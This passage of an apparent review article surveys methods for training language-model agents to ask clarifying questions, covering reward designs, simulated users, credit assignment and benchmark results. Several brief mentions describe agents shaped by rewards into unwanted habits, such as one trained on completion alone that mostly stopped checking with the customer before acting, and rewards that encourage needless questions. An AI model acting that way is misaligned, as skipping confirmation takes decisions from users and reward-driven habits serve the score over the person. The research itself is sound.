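| Always asks, plus double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

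The single-turn preferences came from Starling, a reward model already trained on 3.8 million ordinary comparisons. Double-turn preferences beat it by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which the paper summarises as 4 to 5%. In both cases, training compared clarifying questions only with one another, so the result shows that single-turn judgements are poor at picking out the most useful question. It doesn't show whether annotators also prefer a guess to a question, which was the original conjecture.

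Asking helped even on unambiguous questions, where Llama 2's score rose from about 25 to 38 when it always asked and learned from double-turn preferences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. The simulated user had access to the expected answer, so hints in its replies may also have helped. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating the answer.

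The system in the last row of the table is closest to what an agent needs because it decides for itself whether to ask. It asked about 56 to 61% of the time, close to the 60% of test questions that are ambiguous, but scored 7 to 9 points lower than the system that always asked. The abstract reports a 3% gain in judging when to ask. A decision counted as correct if the model answered directly when the question had one meaning and its answer would have been right, and asked otherwise. With Llama 2, the system made the correct decision 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a method based on prompting, 57.7% for a separate classifier and 55.4% for a system that asked equally often but at random.

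On a different measure, agreement with people's labels of which questions are ambiguous, the separate classifier did better, scoring 59.0% against 53.7%. Random asking scored 52.1%. This makes sense because double-turn labels reward a model for asking when its own answer would fail, which can happen even when the question is clear. But the final F1 was only 0.9 points higher than with random timing, so the model had learned a good deal about what to ask but little about when to ask.

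A trainer may not have several human answers for every request. Zhang and colleagues also sampled up to 20 answers per question from Llama 2 and wrote example clarifying questions to distinguish among them. After double-turn training, models that started from these examples did better than those that started from human-annotated ambiguities, by 2.4 points for Llama 2, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Gemma. Using both sources worked best. For the date filter, a developer could run the agent ten times, see that some runs used the order date and others the payment date, and simulate a user for each.

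These experiments allowed one question per conversation, and a separate model wrote the final answer after the user replied. Using one model for both tasks lowered performance by 1.9 to 4.1 points. A coding agent has to both ask the questions and do the work, usually over many more steps.

### Scoring whole conversations

Other researchers extended the idea to longer exchanges. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) has a model question simulated users, keeps the conversations that make a well-informed reference reply most likely, and fine-tunes the model on them. ACT (Maximillian Chen and colleagues, 2024) generates alternative replies at each step of a conversation and uses preference training to favour the better ones. *CollabLLM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply, and scores the continuations on their length in tokens and how interactive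 a language model judges them to be.

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, argue that STaR-GATE and ACT waste part of the reward. Suppose three conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. A method that keeps the best conversations might imitate the first two equally and ignore the third, and a method based on pairs records only which conversation was better. Their alternative uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning but multiplies each conversation's influence by its reward *r*. For a set of conversations collected before training, it maximises the average of

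*r* × (sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's messages)

A second version scores each conversation against others for the same request, much as GRPO does, so below-average conversations become less likely. Because the conversations are collected once, the simulated user doesn't have to answer live during training. Mukherjee and colleagues report gains over methods modelled on STaR-GATE and ACT on several question-answering datasets.

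To stop an agent from asking endlessly when questions are free, they suggest multiplying the quality of the final answer by γ^*n*, where *n* is the number of questions and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the agent would succeed with probability *p* now and *s* after one more answer, another question pays when

γ*s* > *p*

With γ at 0.95, an agent that guesses the date correctly two times in three should ask, because 0.95 is greater than 0.67. An agent that is 98% sure should proceed without asking. γ thus determines how much reward the agent gives up by interrupting the user.

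### A reward that leaves out the task

Live reinforcement learning can also reward the question itself. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to ask questions in dialogues about bookings. The reward was

R_total = R_format + R_clarify

The format term is 1 if the reply contains the model's reasoning and then a clarifying question, each inside the correct markers. The model can get partial credit for only one of them. The second term is a score from Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the question is relevant, clear and specific, whether it follows from the conversation, and whether it helps the task along. The reward does not depend on whether the user ends up with a booking.

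The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to write about 25,000 training dialogues with ambiguities that the agent could resolve only by asking. They then tested the agent with a simulated user whose goals the agent could not see. A dialogue counted as a success if the agent returned the correct booking.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
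| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Preference training | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.3 |

SpeakRL's task completion rate was 20.5 points higher than the prompted model's, and it took fewer turns, so the questions saved the user time overall. But preference training did almost as well. It used pairs of dialogues with the same goal, one in which the agent asked and succeeded and one in which it didn't ask and failed. The two methods differed by half a point, well within the reported variation of about three points for preference training. Scoring the wording of questions in detail therefore gave no measurable improvement over simply comparing outcomes.

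The reward also doesn't penalize needless questions. As the formula is written, a reply that contains a question earns more than one that doesn't, and every training dialogue contains an ambiguity. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the missing penalty could lead to long or repetitive questions in other settings. They also used the same part of MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues, for both training and evaluation, so the agent may have done better in the test than it would on unfamiliar requests. Adding complete requests to the test would show whether the agent learned to ask only when it needs to.

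### Adding questions before reinforcement learning

An outcome reward does little to teach an agent to ask questions if it hardly ever asks them, because most training groups contain no question to reinforce. SpeakRL's format term solves this by rewarding questions directly, but the agent may then ask too many. Another remedy is to add questions to the agent's example transcripts first, then use an outcome reward to select which ones to keep.

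Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. Social meta-learning is a term from child psychology for learning how to learn from other people. The researchers turned 2,000 competition mathematics problems into conversations between a student, the model being trained, and a teacher, a second model that had the correct answer. The student had up to four turns to solve each problem, and the teacher commented on its attempts. The reward depended on whether the student reached a valid solution, with a discount for each turn. The student was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, trained with GRPO in groups of eight.

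Training with a teacher helped on problems revealed in parts over several turns, even though every training problem was complete. On the mathematics tasks of the Lost-in-Conversation benchmark, which presents problems this way, the untrained model solved 62.7%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 63.7% without a teacher and 69.9% with one. After either kind of training, the model solved about 94% when it saw the whole problem at once.

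Left to itself, however, the model discovered only slowly that asking questions was useful. Cook and colleagues therefore added a stage that they call Q-priming. While generating the example conversations, they sometimes replaced an incorrect attempt by the student with a question. At turn *t*, the probability of doing so was

0.75^*t* if the attempt was wrong, and 0 if it was right

This gives 75% at the first turn, 56% at the second and 42% at the third, so most of the questions come early. To make the questions useful, the researchers showed the student model its own failed attempt and the teacher's solution, and told it to write an informative question. They then trained the student on these conversations with supervised fine-tuning before starting reinforcement learning.

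The model kept asking clarifying questions after reinforcement learning, and it solved more problems than a model trained in the same two stages without the added questions. On Lost-in-Conversation, the fully trained model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question as the model before training, and it made far fewer premature attempts at an answer. This comparison covers both stages together, so the added questions may account for only part of the increase.

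The benchmark is also a weak test of the questions themselves. It rewards waiting, because its simulated user reveals the next piece of the problem at every turn, whatever the model has written. A model that wrote "Go on" would receive the same information as one that asked the right question. The training has a similar weakness for teaching clarification, because its questions ask for help with hard problems that are already fully stated. In the shop, an agent with that habit might ask the employee how to write the database query, which the employee doesn't know and the agent should.

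### Patient and impatient users

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed the exploration problem by making the assistant ask in every rollout. The assistant writes descriptions for an image generator. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, used a language model to split each into separate details, hid 1 to 15 of the details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user with the full description answered the assistant's questions. A judge then checked which hidden details appeared in the assistant's final description.

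The reward was the share of hidden details recovered, with each detail weighted equally. If the request had lost ten details and the final description contained seven of them, the assistant scored 0.7. When the researchers weighted the details by importance in their evaluation, the assistants' rankings did not change.

This reward depends only on the final description, but it still reflects the value of each question. Suppose the assistant would recover 15% of the details without asking, 40% after one answer and 60% after two. The first question added 25 points and the second added 20, and their total, 45, is the final score minus the starting score. The starting score is fixed for a given request, so raising the final score means asking more valuable questions, provided the assistant uses the answers well. However, the final score alone doesn't show how much each question contributed, and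 the training gave every question in a rollout the same credit.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, trained on 290 requests with 32 rollouts for each. The researchers credited each rollout with its reward minus the group's average, so details that any rollout could guess from the request added no credit. In this *fixed-asking* mode, the assistant had to ask as many questions as there were hidden details, though it did not know the number in advance. The comparison within each group was therefore between better and worse questions, not between asking and guessing.

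One assistant trained with a patient user, who answered every question. Another trained with an impatient user, who could stop at any point. If *B* is the largest number of questions allowed, the probability that this user stops after at most *b* answers is

(*b*/*B*)^1.5

With a limit of ten questions, the user stops after one answer 3% of the time, stops after five or fewer 35% of the time, and answers all ten 15% of the time. All 32 rollouts for a request had equally patient users, so no rollout could score higher just because its user was willing to answer more questions.

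The researchers tested the assistants on 78 new requests. Besides fixed asking, they used *open asking*, in which the assistant decided before each question whether to continue and could ask at most twice as many questions as there were hidden details. The table gives the increase in recovered details over the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Test condition | Trained with a patient user | Trained with an impatient user |
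|---|---|---|
| Fixed asking, patient user | +50.6 | +48.7 |
| Fixed asking, impatient user | +40.7 | +37.6 |
| Open asking, patient user | +57.7 | +50.9 |
| Open asking, impatient user | +49.2 | +44.9 |
| No questions allowed | −1.2 | +3.4 |

With fixed asking and a patient user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, the assistant trained with a patient user recovered 78.2%, and the one trained with an impatient user recovered 76.4%. When they could not ask, all three recovered between 14% and 18%. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions and its use of the answers, but hardly changed how well it guessed without asking.

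Some of the improvement came with longer exchanges. With fixed asking, the trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the answers were 7 to 10 words longer. A long question can cover several details at once, and the simulated user still answers it. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the lengths of questions, answers and descriptions, the advantage under open asking shrank to between 6 and 17 points, and one of the four differences was no longer statistically significant. This adjustment probably removes too much, since a good question also gets a fuller answer, so the true gain in question quality should lie between the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

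When the assistants could decide when to stop asking, they stopped too early. With a patient user, the patient-trained assistant got 1.9 fewer answers than in fixed asking, and the impatient-trained one got 4.8 fewer. Across conditions, the share of details recovered fell by 7 to 13 points on average. The reward can't have taught them to stop early, since it included no penalty for questions and a patient user would have answered more of them. More likely, they stopped early because training never included the decision. The assistant always asked a set number of questions, so nothing corrected whatever tendency to stop the model already had. Forcing the agent to ask solves the exploration problem for what to ask, but not for when to stop.

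Training with impatient users didn't help either. Pranav and colleagues had expected it to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, in case the user left. But when tested with an impatient user, the assistant trained with one recovered fewer details than the assistant trained with a patient user (65.9% against 69.1% in fixed asking, and 57.7% against 61.9% in open asking). This may be partly because every hidden detail earned the same reward, so the assistant had little to gain by asking about the subject of the picture before the colour of the curtains.

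### Seventy-six people and a photograph

The study then tested the assistant with people, which most work on this subject does not do. Pranav and colleagues report that *UserRL* (2025), an earlier project that trained assistants with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and puzzles, did so with five participants. Their own preregistered study analysed 456 sessions with 76 participants. In each session, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Every participant used both the untrained model and the assistant trained with a patient user.

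| Average per session | Untrained model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity, final description to reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, generated image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The similarity scores compare embeddings, with 1 being a perfect match, so the gains are small in absolute terms but about twice as large with the trained assistant. People using it answered fewer questions, read and wrote more words, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The advantage was clearest when a participant answered three to five questions, and was not statistically significant when they answered none or one.

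This is better evidence than any result from simulated users alone, but the task suited the method. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they knew the answer to nearly every question, and only one picture counted as right. By contrast, the employee who wants a date filter may not have thought about refunds at all. The study also didn't test whether the assistant could judge when to stop asking, because it asked a question at every turn until the participant chose to stop. It measured whether the trained assistant's pictures were closer to the photograph, but not whether the participants preferred that assistant.

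People also behaved differently from the simulated impatient user, whose patience did not depend on the assistant. Participants gave the trained assistant fewer answers, perhaps because they felt sooner that they had said what mattered. Pranav and colleagues suggest that a better simulator would make the user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing.

### What one phone maker discloses

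Cursor has described how a reward led Composer to ask too many questions, but vivo, a phone maker, has published more about how it teaches an agent to involve the user. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates phone apps by tapping, typing and swiping. Two of its fourteen actions involve the user. With `clarify`, the agent asks one question covering all the missing information and resumes when the user answers. With `call_user`, it stops at the current screen, gives a reason and hands over control when the next step, such as a payment or a deletion, has a consequence that it has no right to accept for the user.

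The split roughly follows the difference between a clarifying question and a confirmation request, though the agent can also use the clarify action to ask for confirmation. A separate action for handing over control is stricter than a request for approval, because the user, not the agent, makes the payment.

The agent learns when to use these actions from supervised fine-tuning on expert-verified examples. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, on hundreds of phones with live apps, and its main reward concerns progress and economy:

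R = 0.5 × (necessary sub-goals reached ÷ necessary sub-goals) + 0.5 × (necessary sub-goals ÷ steps taken)

A language model acting as judge decides which sub-goals were necessary. If a task has five and the agent reaches them all in eight steps, it scores 0.81. Asking a question adds a ninth step and lowers the score to 0.78, unless the judge counts getting the answer as a sixth necessary sub-goal, which raises it to 0.83. If the agent skips the question, guesses wrong and reaches only four of the five in eight steps, it scores 0.71. Under this formula, a question that prevents a failure raises the score, while the effect of any other question depends on whether the judge counts getting the answer as a necessary sub-goal.

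The judge also rates each step as necessary, harmless but useless, or harmful, so it can credit a good question directly. The training adds a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, which vivo AI Lab says protects the safety boundaries learned earlier. In the experiment with the lost "yes", by contrast, the agent was trained with a completion reward alone and mostly stopped checking with the customer.

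vivo's own benchmark builds consultation into the definition of success. Nearly 40% of its 150 tasks require the agent to stop and involve the user at some point. An agent that passes a decision about money or private data without handing over control fails the task, even if the payment goes through correctly. BlueLM-GUI completed 87.4% of the tasks, and the best competing model, Seed2.1-Pro, completed 82.3%. Qwen3.8-Max slightly outscored BlueLM-GUI on AndroidWorld, a public test of operating a phone, with 85.3% against 84.9%, but managed only 64.2% on vivo's benchmark.

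That gap fits the company's claim that a model can be skilled at operating a phone without having good judgement about when to consult the user. It is weak evidence for the training method, though, because the company wrote the benchmark, chose what to emphasise based on its own models' failures, and trained the judges that scored it. The overall score also combines consulting the user with refusing unsuitable requests and simply carrying out tasks, so it cannot show how much of the lead came from asking at the right moment.

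## Giving credit to individual questions

The judge in vivo's training rates every step an agent takes on a phone, but plain GRPO gives all the steps of a rollout the same credit. Suppose in one rollout of the date-filter task the agent searches the project for "report", runs the identical search again, asks "Order date or payment date?", builds the filter from the answer and passes the tests. If half of the eight rollouts in the group pass, each of these steps gets a credit of +1, including the pointless second search. In another rollout the agent asks the same question and gets the same answer but then misspells a column name, so the tests fail and the question gets −1.

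**Credit assignment** means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a final score. GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same credit, which is noisy but correct on average. A useful question makes success more likely and a repeated search makes no difference, so over enough rollouts the question gains credit and the search's credit averages out to near zero. But rollouts take a lot of compute, and a long task may contain only one or two questions among dozens of steps. Methods that credit questions separately try to get the same result from fewer rollouts.

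### How much the reply helps a frozen model

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) proposes CIGAsk, which rewards a question for its information gain, as Deng and colleagues did, but measures that gain by the probability of the right answer instead of the probability of the customer's goal. The method needs tasks with a short, known answer. For an example that fits, suppose the shop's employee asks for the March total instead of a filter, and the total by payment date is the right one.

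A frozen copy of the language model, which training never updates, calculates the probability of the right total twice. The first time it sees the whole conversation, and the second time it sees the same conversation with the user's reply blanked out. The information gain is

IG = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Li and colleagues limit this number to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3 to get the question's reward. The probabilities below are invented.

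| What happens | Without the reply | With the reply | Information gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order date or payment date?" gets the answer "payment date" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 | +0.29 |
| A question about the colour of the page | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| A good question gets a misleading reply | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| The reply settles one of many doubts | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.10 | +0.33 |

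The last row earns more than the first because logarithms measure relative change, and the probability of success triples. The value of information, *s* − *p*, is only 0.02 in the last row, compared with 0.50 in the first. Rewarding relative change helps when a request lacks several details, since the first answer rarely makes success likely. But a question can earn a good reward while the agent remains almost certain to fail.

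The final score goes through GRPO as usual, and every step of the rollout shares it. CIGAsk then compares the question rewards within the group and adds the result only to the credit for the question itself. A question therefore gains extra credit if it was more informative than the other questions the agent asked about the same request. If only one rollout in the group asks a question, that question's reward equals the average, so it gets no extra credit.

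### An end bonus for asking at the right time

Information gain can't reward a question that the agent never asks. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus at the end of each rollout, based on whether the request is labeled ambiguous or clear in the training data.

| | Agent asks at least once | Agent never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus is asymmetric because the bottom-right cell gives an agent nothing for leaving a clear request alone, which favours asking. If the agent thinks a request is ambiguous with probability *q*, its average bonus is 0.6*q* − 0.3 for asking and −0.3*q* for not asking. Counting the bonus alone, it should therefore ask whenever *q* exceeds one third. If both correct choices earned +0.3, the threshold would be one half.

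The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using five rollouts per request and up to three questions per rollout. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to answer only what the agent asked and to push back on vague questions. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated about 1,300 example conversations. These are the results for the 7B model, which was trained separately for each of the three benchmarks.

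| Benchmark | Material | Ambiguous requests | Score after imitation only | Score with CIGAsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC | Questions about financial tables | 16% | 0.581 | 0.795 |
| AbgCoQA | Conversations about a passage | 22% | 0.638 | 0.724 |
| AmbigNQ | Open factual questions | 79% | 0.109 | 0.511 |

The scores measure word overlap with the right answer on PACIFIC and AbgCoQA, and the share of exact matches on AmbigNQ. On PACIFIC, the model never asked a question after imitation training alone, so part of each gain presumably comes from getting information from the user.

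One PACIFIC question asks for a company's operating loss carryforward without saying which year. A model that had been prompted, but not trained, to ask clarifying questions asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user restated the request, and the model answered 131,028. The trained model asked, "Which period are you asking about?", learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure, 73,260.

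On PACIFIC, the 7B model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Clear requests are about five times as common as ambiguous ones in PACIFIC, so if the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, about 60% of the requests the model asked about needed no question. A Gemma-2-9B version trained with the same reward asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. The unnecessary questions may therefore come from the Qwen model or from chance, since the researchers ran each configuration only once.

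They also trained versions without each reward.

| Version (PACIFIC, 7B) | Score | Score when it asked | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| No end bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

The end bonus is the main reason the models ask questions, and information gain makes the questions more useful. Information gain had a larger effect on the 3B model, whose answers after a question scored close to zero without it. Without the end bonus, about twice as many of the 7B model's questions went wrong. Often the model answered its own question or restated the request as a statement, which gave the simulated user nothing to answer.

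Freezing the scoring model also mattered. When the model in training scored its own questions, the same question could earn a different reward from one stage to the next. That version scored 0.607 on PACIFIC, compared with 0.744 for the version without information gain, and it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. One run of each is weak evidence, but a reward that changed during training seems to have been worse than no information-gain reward.

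The reward also depends on the simulated user giving the right reply. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-3B as the simulated user, and its answers matched the user's intent in only one of the eight conversations they checked. When asked which expense the user meant, it named research and development instead of the intended selling and administrative costs. A good question can lose points after such a reply, and the trained model's score fell to 0.677. With the 7B version of Qwen, all eight replies were consistent and the score was 0.783.

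### How much the reply changes the agent's next step

CIGAsk would be hard to apply to the shop's date filter, because many different programs would pass the tests and no single text is the right answer. *InfoPO* (2026) avoids this problem by using the agent's next action after the user replies, such as writing a filter on the payment-date column. The method calculates how likely the agent was to take that action with the reply and with the reply hidden. The question's reward is the average change in log-probability over the tokens, or pieces of text, that make up the action. If hiding the reply "the payment date" cuts the probability of that edit from 0.8 to 0.3, the question gets credit.

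This reward measures how much a reply changes the agent's next step, whether or not the change is an improvement. If the employee mistakenly replies "the order date", the step changes just as much, and the question gets just as much reward. *InfoPO* combines the reward with credit from the final score, which should correct some of these cases. The agent in training is also the scoring model, an arrangement that did badly in Li and colleagues' test, though they used their own formula.

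The two rewards would also treat confirmation requests differently. A customer's "yes" to a return is so predictable that CIGAsk would give the request almost no reward. *InfoPO* would reward the request only if the agent acts differently when the "yes" is missing, rather than going ahead anyway.

### Which details matter and which the user knows

Researchers can also score questions without seeing what the answers lead to. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this for coding, because running a coding agent for up to 30 steps to judge each set of questions would be too expensive, and the result wouldn't show which question had helped. They first studied what makes a question useful, then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions before a separate agent starts work.

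For the study they read expert comments on 112 badly underspecified issues from SWE-bench and sorted the missing information into six kinds. They then had GPT-5 remove one or more kinds from complete issues, and ran an open-weight coding agent, Seed OSS 36B, on 700 of the results. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete. To estimate how much each kind of information contributed, they used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging the difference each input makes across possible combinations. Scaled to add up to 100%, the values were:

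| Kind of information | Share of estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of the failure | 34% |
| How to implement the fix | 18% |
| Software versions and environment | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | 11% |
| External references | 7% |

The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only a tendency. This order also conflicts with *RealSWE*, which found that expected behaviour is the most important thing for people to include in a bug report. An error message often gives the file and line where the program failed, which may be why it helps an agent so much.

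Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that people most often leave out information that matters less, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the table of missing information, 65% of the issues lack error information and 33% lack the expected behaviour, while the text swaps the two percentages. If the table is right, people most often omit the most valuable information.

The researchers then had GPT-5 judge which questions a user could answer. A question counted as answerable if its answer was missing from the shortened issue but present in the full one. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see or do, such as an error report, the Python version or running a command. Unanswerable ones were about the software's internals or the effects of a hypothetical change. In the shop, "Which date does the accountant use?" is answerable, and "Which table should the query join first?"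 is not. The differences between the two groups were small, and a real user may know more or less than the full issue contains.

CLARITI, based on Qwen3 8B, learned from these findings through a reward with four stages. A second language model judges each set of questions:

1. **No repetition of the request.** The score is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the issue. A set that scores below 0.5 earns nothing and goes no further.
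2. **Variety.** The score falls for questions that resemble one another or resemble questions about other issues. Sets below 0.5 again earn nothing.
3. **Answerability.** The score is the share of questions whose answers are in the full issue.
4. **Relevance.** Each question gets a weight according to the kind of information it asks for, and the score is the average weight.

The reward is the average of the four scores. The order of the checks matters because a useless question can easily pass the later ones. If an issue says that the build fails with exit code 1, "What exit code does the build return?" is answerable and about an error, but useless because the issue already gives the answer. Dividing by the number of questions means adding a weak question usually lowers the score.

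The test used 250 shortened issues, with GPT-5 as the simulated user and the same coding agent throughout.

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two were roughly level, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It asked for error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. The judge found only 37% of CLARITI's questions answerable, about the same share as GPT-5's, so a user could have answered roughly one of its three questions.

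Leaving out the relevance stage in training lowered the success rate to 32.0%, and leaving out the answerability stage lowered it to 24.4%. The reason for the second drop isn't clear. The version trained without the answerability stage still asked answerable questions 34% of the time. A version trained only by imitation did so 38% of the time but solved 24.2% of the issues, asking 1.5 questions on average. Answerability alone evidently doesn't predict success well. CLARITI also asks all its questions before the coding agent opens the project, so its reward doesn't cover questions that come up during the work.

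### Looking ahead to the final answer

A question can be valuable because its answer helps the agent decide what to ask next. If the agent learns that the shop's report is for a tax return, for example, it knows to ask about refunds. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called DialogGRPO to give such questions credit.

The researchers started with complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant, listed the goals and details in each, and removed some of them. Before training, a strong language model, GLM-5.1, wrote several possible questions for each point in the conversation. A simulated user replied, and the researchers mapped how the conversation could continue. Conversations that had recovered the same details counted as the same point on the map, regardless of question order.

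Each question then gets the sum of two rewards. The immediate reward is a fixed amount for each hidden detail the reply reveals, up to a cap. The look-ahead reward is the average result of several continuations sampled from the map. Each continuation's result is the quality of its final answer minus a small deduction for each turn. A question that reveals nothing gets the average look-ahead reward at that point, minus the deduction for one turn.

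In an invented example, the shop's request lacks the date, the refund rule and the currency. Each detail earns 0.10 immediately, for at most two details, and each turn subtracts 0.05.

| Question | Details revealed | Immediate reward | Look-ahead reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order date or payment date?" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| "Which currency?" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| One message asking about all three | 3 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
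| "Can you tell me more?" | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The date and currency questions reveal the same amount, and only the look-ahead reward separates them. The cap keeps one very productive question from making the differences among the others seem negligible, and here it lowers the long message's reward by 0.10. The long message still scores highest because the cap does not apply to the look-ahead reward and the simulated user answers every part of a message that matches a hidden detail. A trainer who wants short questions would also need to deduct for length.

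Training compares the questions available at the same point, as GRPO does with rollouts, and has the agent imitate the better ones more strongly. It needs no live simulated user. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions on 88% of requests with an unclear goal and 91% of requests that also lacked details, but only 5% of complete ones. Before training, it asked on 2% of each type. Prompting the untrained model to ask raised the rate to 38% and 47% on the vague requests, but also to 43% on complete ones.

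Most of this improvement came from the mapped conversations. A model that only imitated the highest-reward paths asked about 82% and 86% of the vague requests, and 6% of the complete ones. The rewards added a few points and helped the agent recover more with each question. On requests with an unclear goal, removing the look-ahead reward lowered the final answers' coverage of what the user wanted from 0.64 to 0.58. Removing the immediate reward lowered coverage to 0.60 and reduced the details recovered per turn from 0.76 to 0.68.

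The results also depend on test requests and a simulated user built the same way as those in training. On AmbigQA, which was not used in training, the model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1%.

### The same situation in different rollouts

A map of possible conversations is hard to build when the agent is also searching, editing files or making bookings, because the number of possible histories is enormous. Comparing rollouts directly is also hard because two conversations almost never match word for word. STAGPO, which Bao and colleagues developed for their experiments with partly inaudible customers, compares turns that reach the same situation even if the words differ.

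Before each action, the agent writes a short note, hidden from the customer, that records what the task needs, what information is missing, and the results of its latest tool calls. A program reduces the note to a few facts. In ToolWOZ's booking tasks, these are the kind of booking, the action the agent is working towards, which details it already knows, and the outcome of its last tool call. The program ignores the values of the details, so turns from two rollouts can match if the agent knows the number of guests in both, even if the numbers differ. If turns from at least three of the eight rollouts match, they form a comparison group.

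Each turn in the group gets a value of 0.95^*k* × *R*, where *R* is the final reward and *k* is the number of turns left in the rollout. A turn's extra credit is its value minus the group's average value, divided by the spread of final rewards for the task. STAGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO credit.

The researchers constructed an example with three rollouts in which an agent tries to book a restaurant. In each, the agent has just received search results and has the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day. In two rollouts, it asks for the day and later makes the booking. In the third, it tries to book without the day at turn 5, fails, and runs out of turns. Four of the task's eight rollouts succeed, so ordinary GRPO gives each successful rollout +1 and each failed one −1. The average value in the comparison group is 0.544, which fits successes that came three and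 five turns later.

| What the agent does | Value | Extra credit | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day, succeeds three turns later | 0.857 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day, succeeds five turns later | 0.774 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without the day, fails | 0 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The failed rollout's first four turns may have been sensible, and the attempt to book without the day is now penalized more than they are. But the credit still depends on how each rollout ended. If an agent asked for the day and then failed because of an unrelated mistake, its question would also get −2.09.

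With 40% of the customer's sentences hidden in both training and testing, Qwen3.5-2B completed an average of 76.8% of the ToolWOZ tasks over three training runs with STAGPO and 72.0% over three with GRPO. The STAGPO runs ranged from 75.7% to 77.4%, and the GRPO runs from 69.1% to 75.2%. *InfoPO* scored 74.0% in the same test, and UserRL 57.9%.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful dialogues before STAGPO training, but not before GRPO training. Changing the starting point reversed the result.

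| | Started from the original model | Started after imitating 33 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| STAGPO | 67.1% | 76.8% |

STAGPO beats GRPO only when it follows an imitation step, and the 4.8-point lead compares the best version of each method. The imitation step probably helps STAGPO by making the agent's notes more uniform. With it, the share of turns in a comparison group rose from 30% to 48% during training, and without it the share fell from 24% to 19%. GRPO may have done worse after imitation because it credited every step in a successful rollout, including repeated, useless tool calls.

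On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the same small model scored 40.6% with STAGPO and 24.0% with GRPO from the original model. GRPO reached 39.6% after the imitation step, so that step could account for nearly all of STAGPO's apparent gain. For a new kind of work, someone also has to decide which facts make two situations the same. This would be harder in a software project than in restaurant booking, where the list of required details is fixed.

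### Bonuses that did not help

Bao and colleagues arrived at STAGPO after simpler ideas failed. One was the 0.1 bonus for repair moves, which rarely changed the signal. More than a third of those bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message. They also tried giving the bonus only when a question recovered a lost detail, but the signal then differed from the task score in just 1.9% of groups, and the success rate did not measurably improve.

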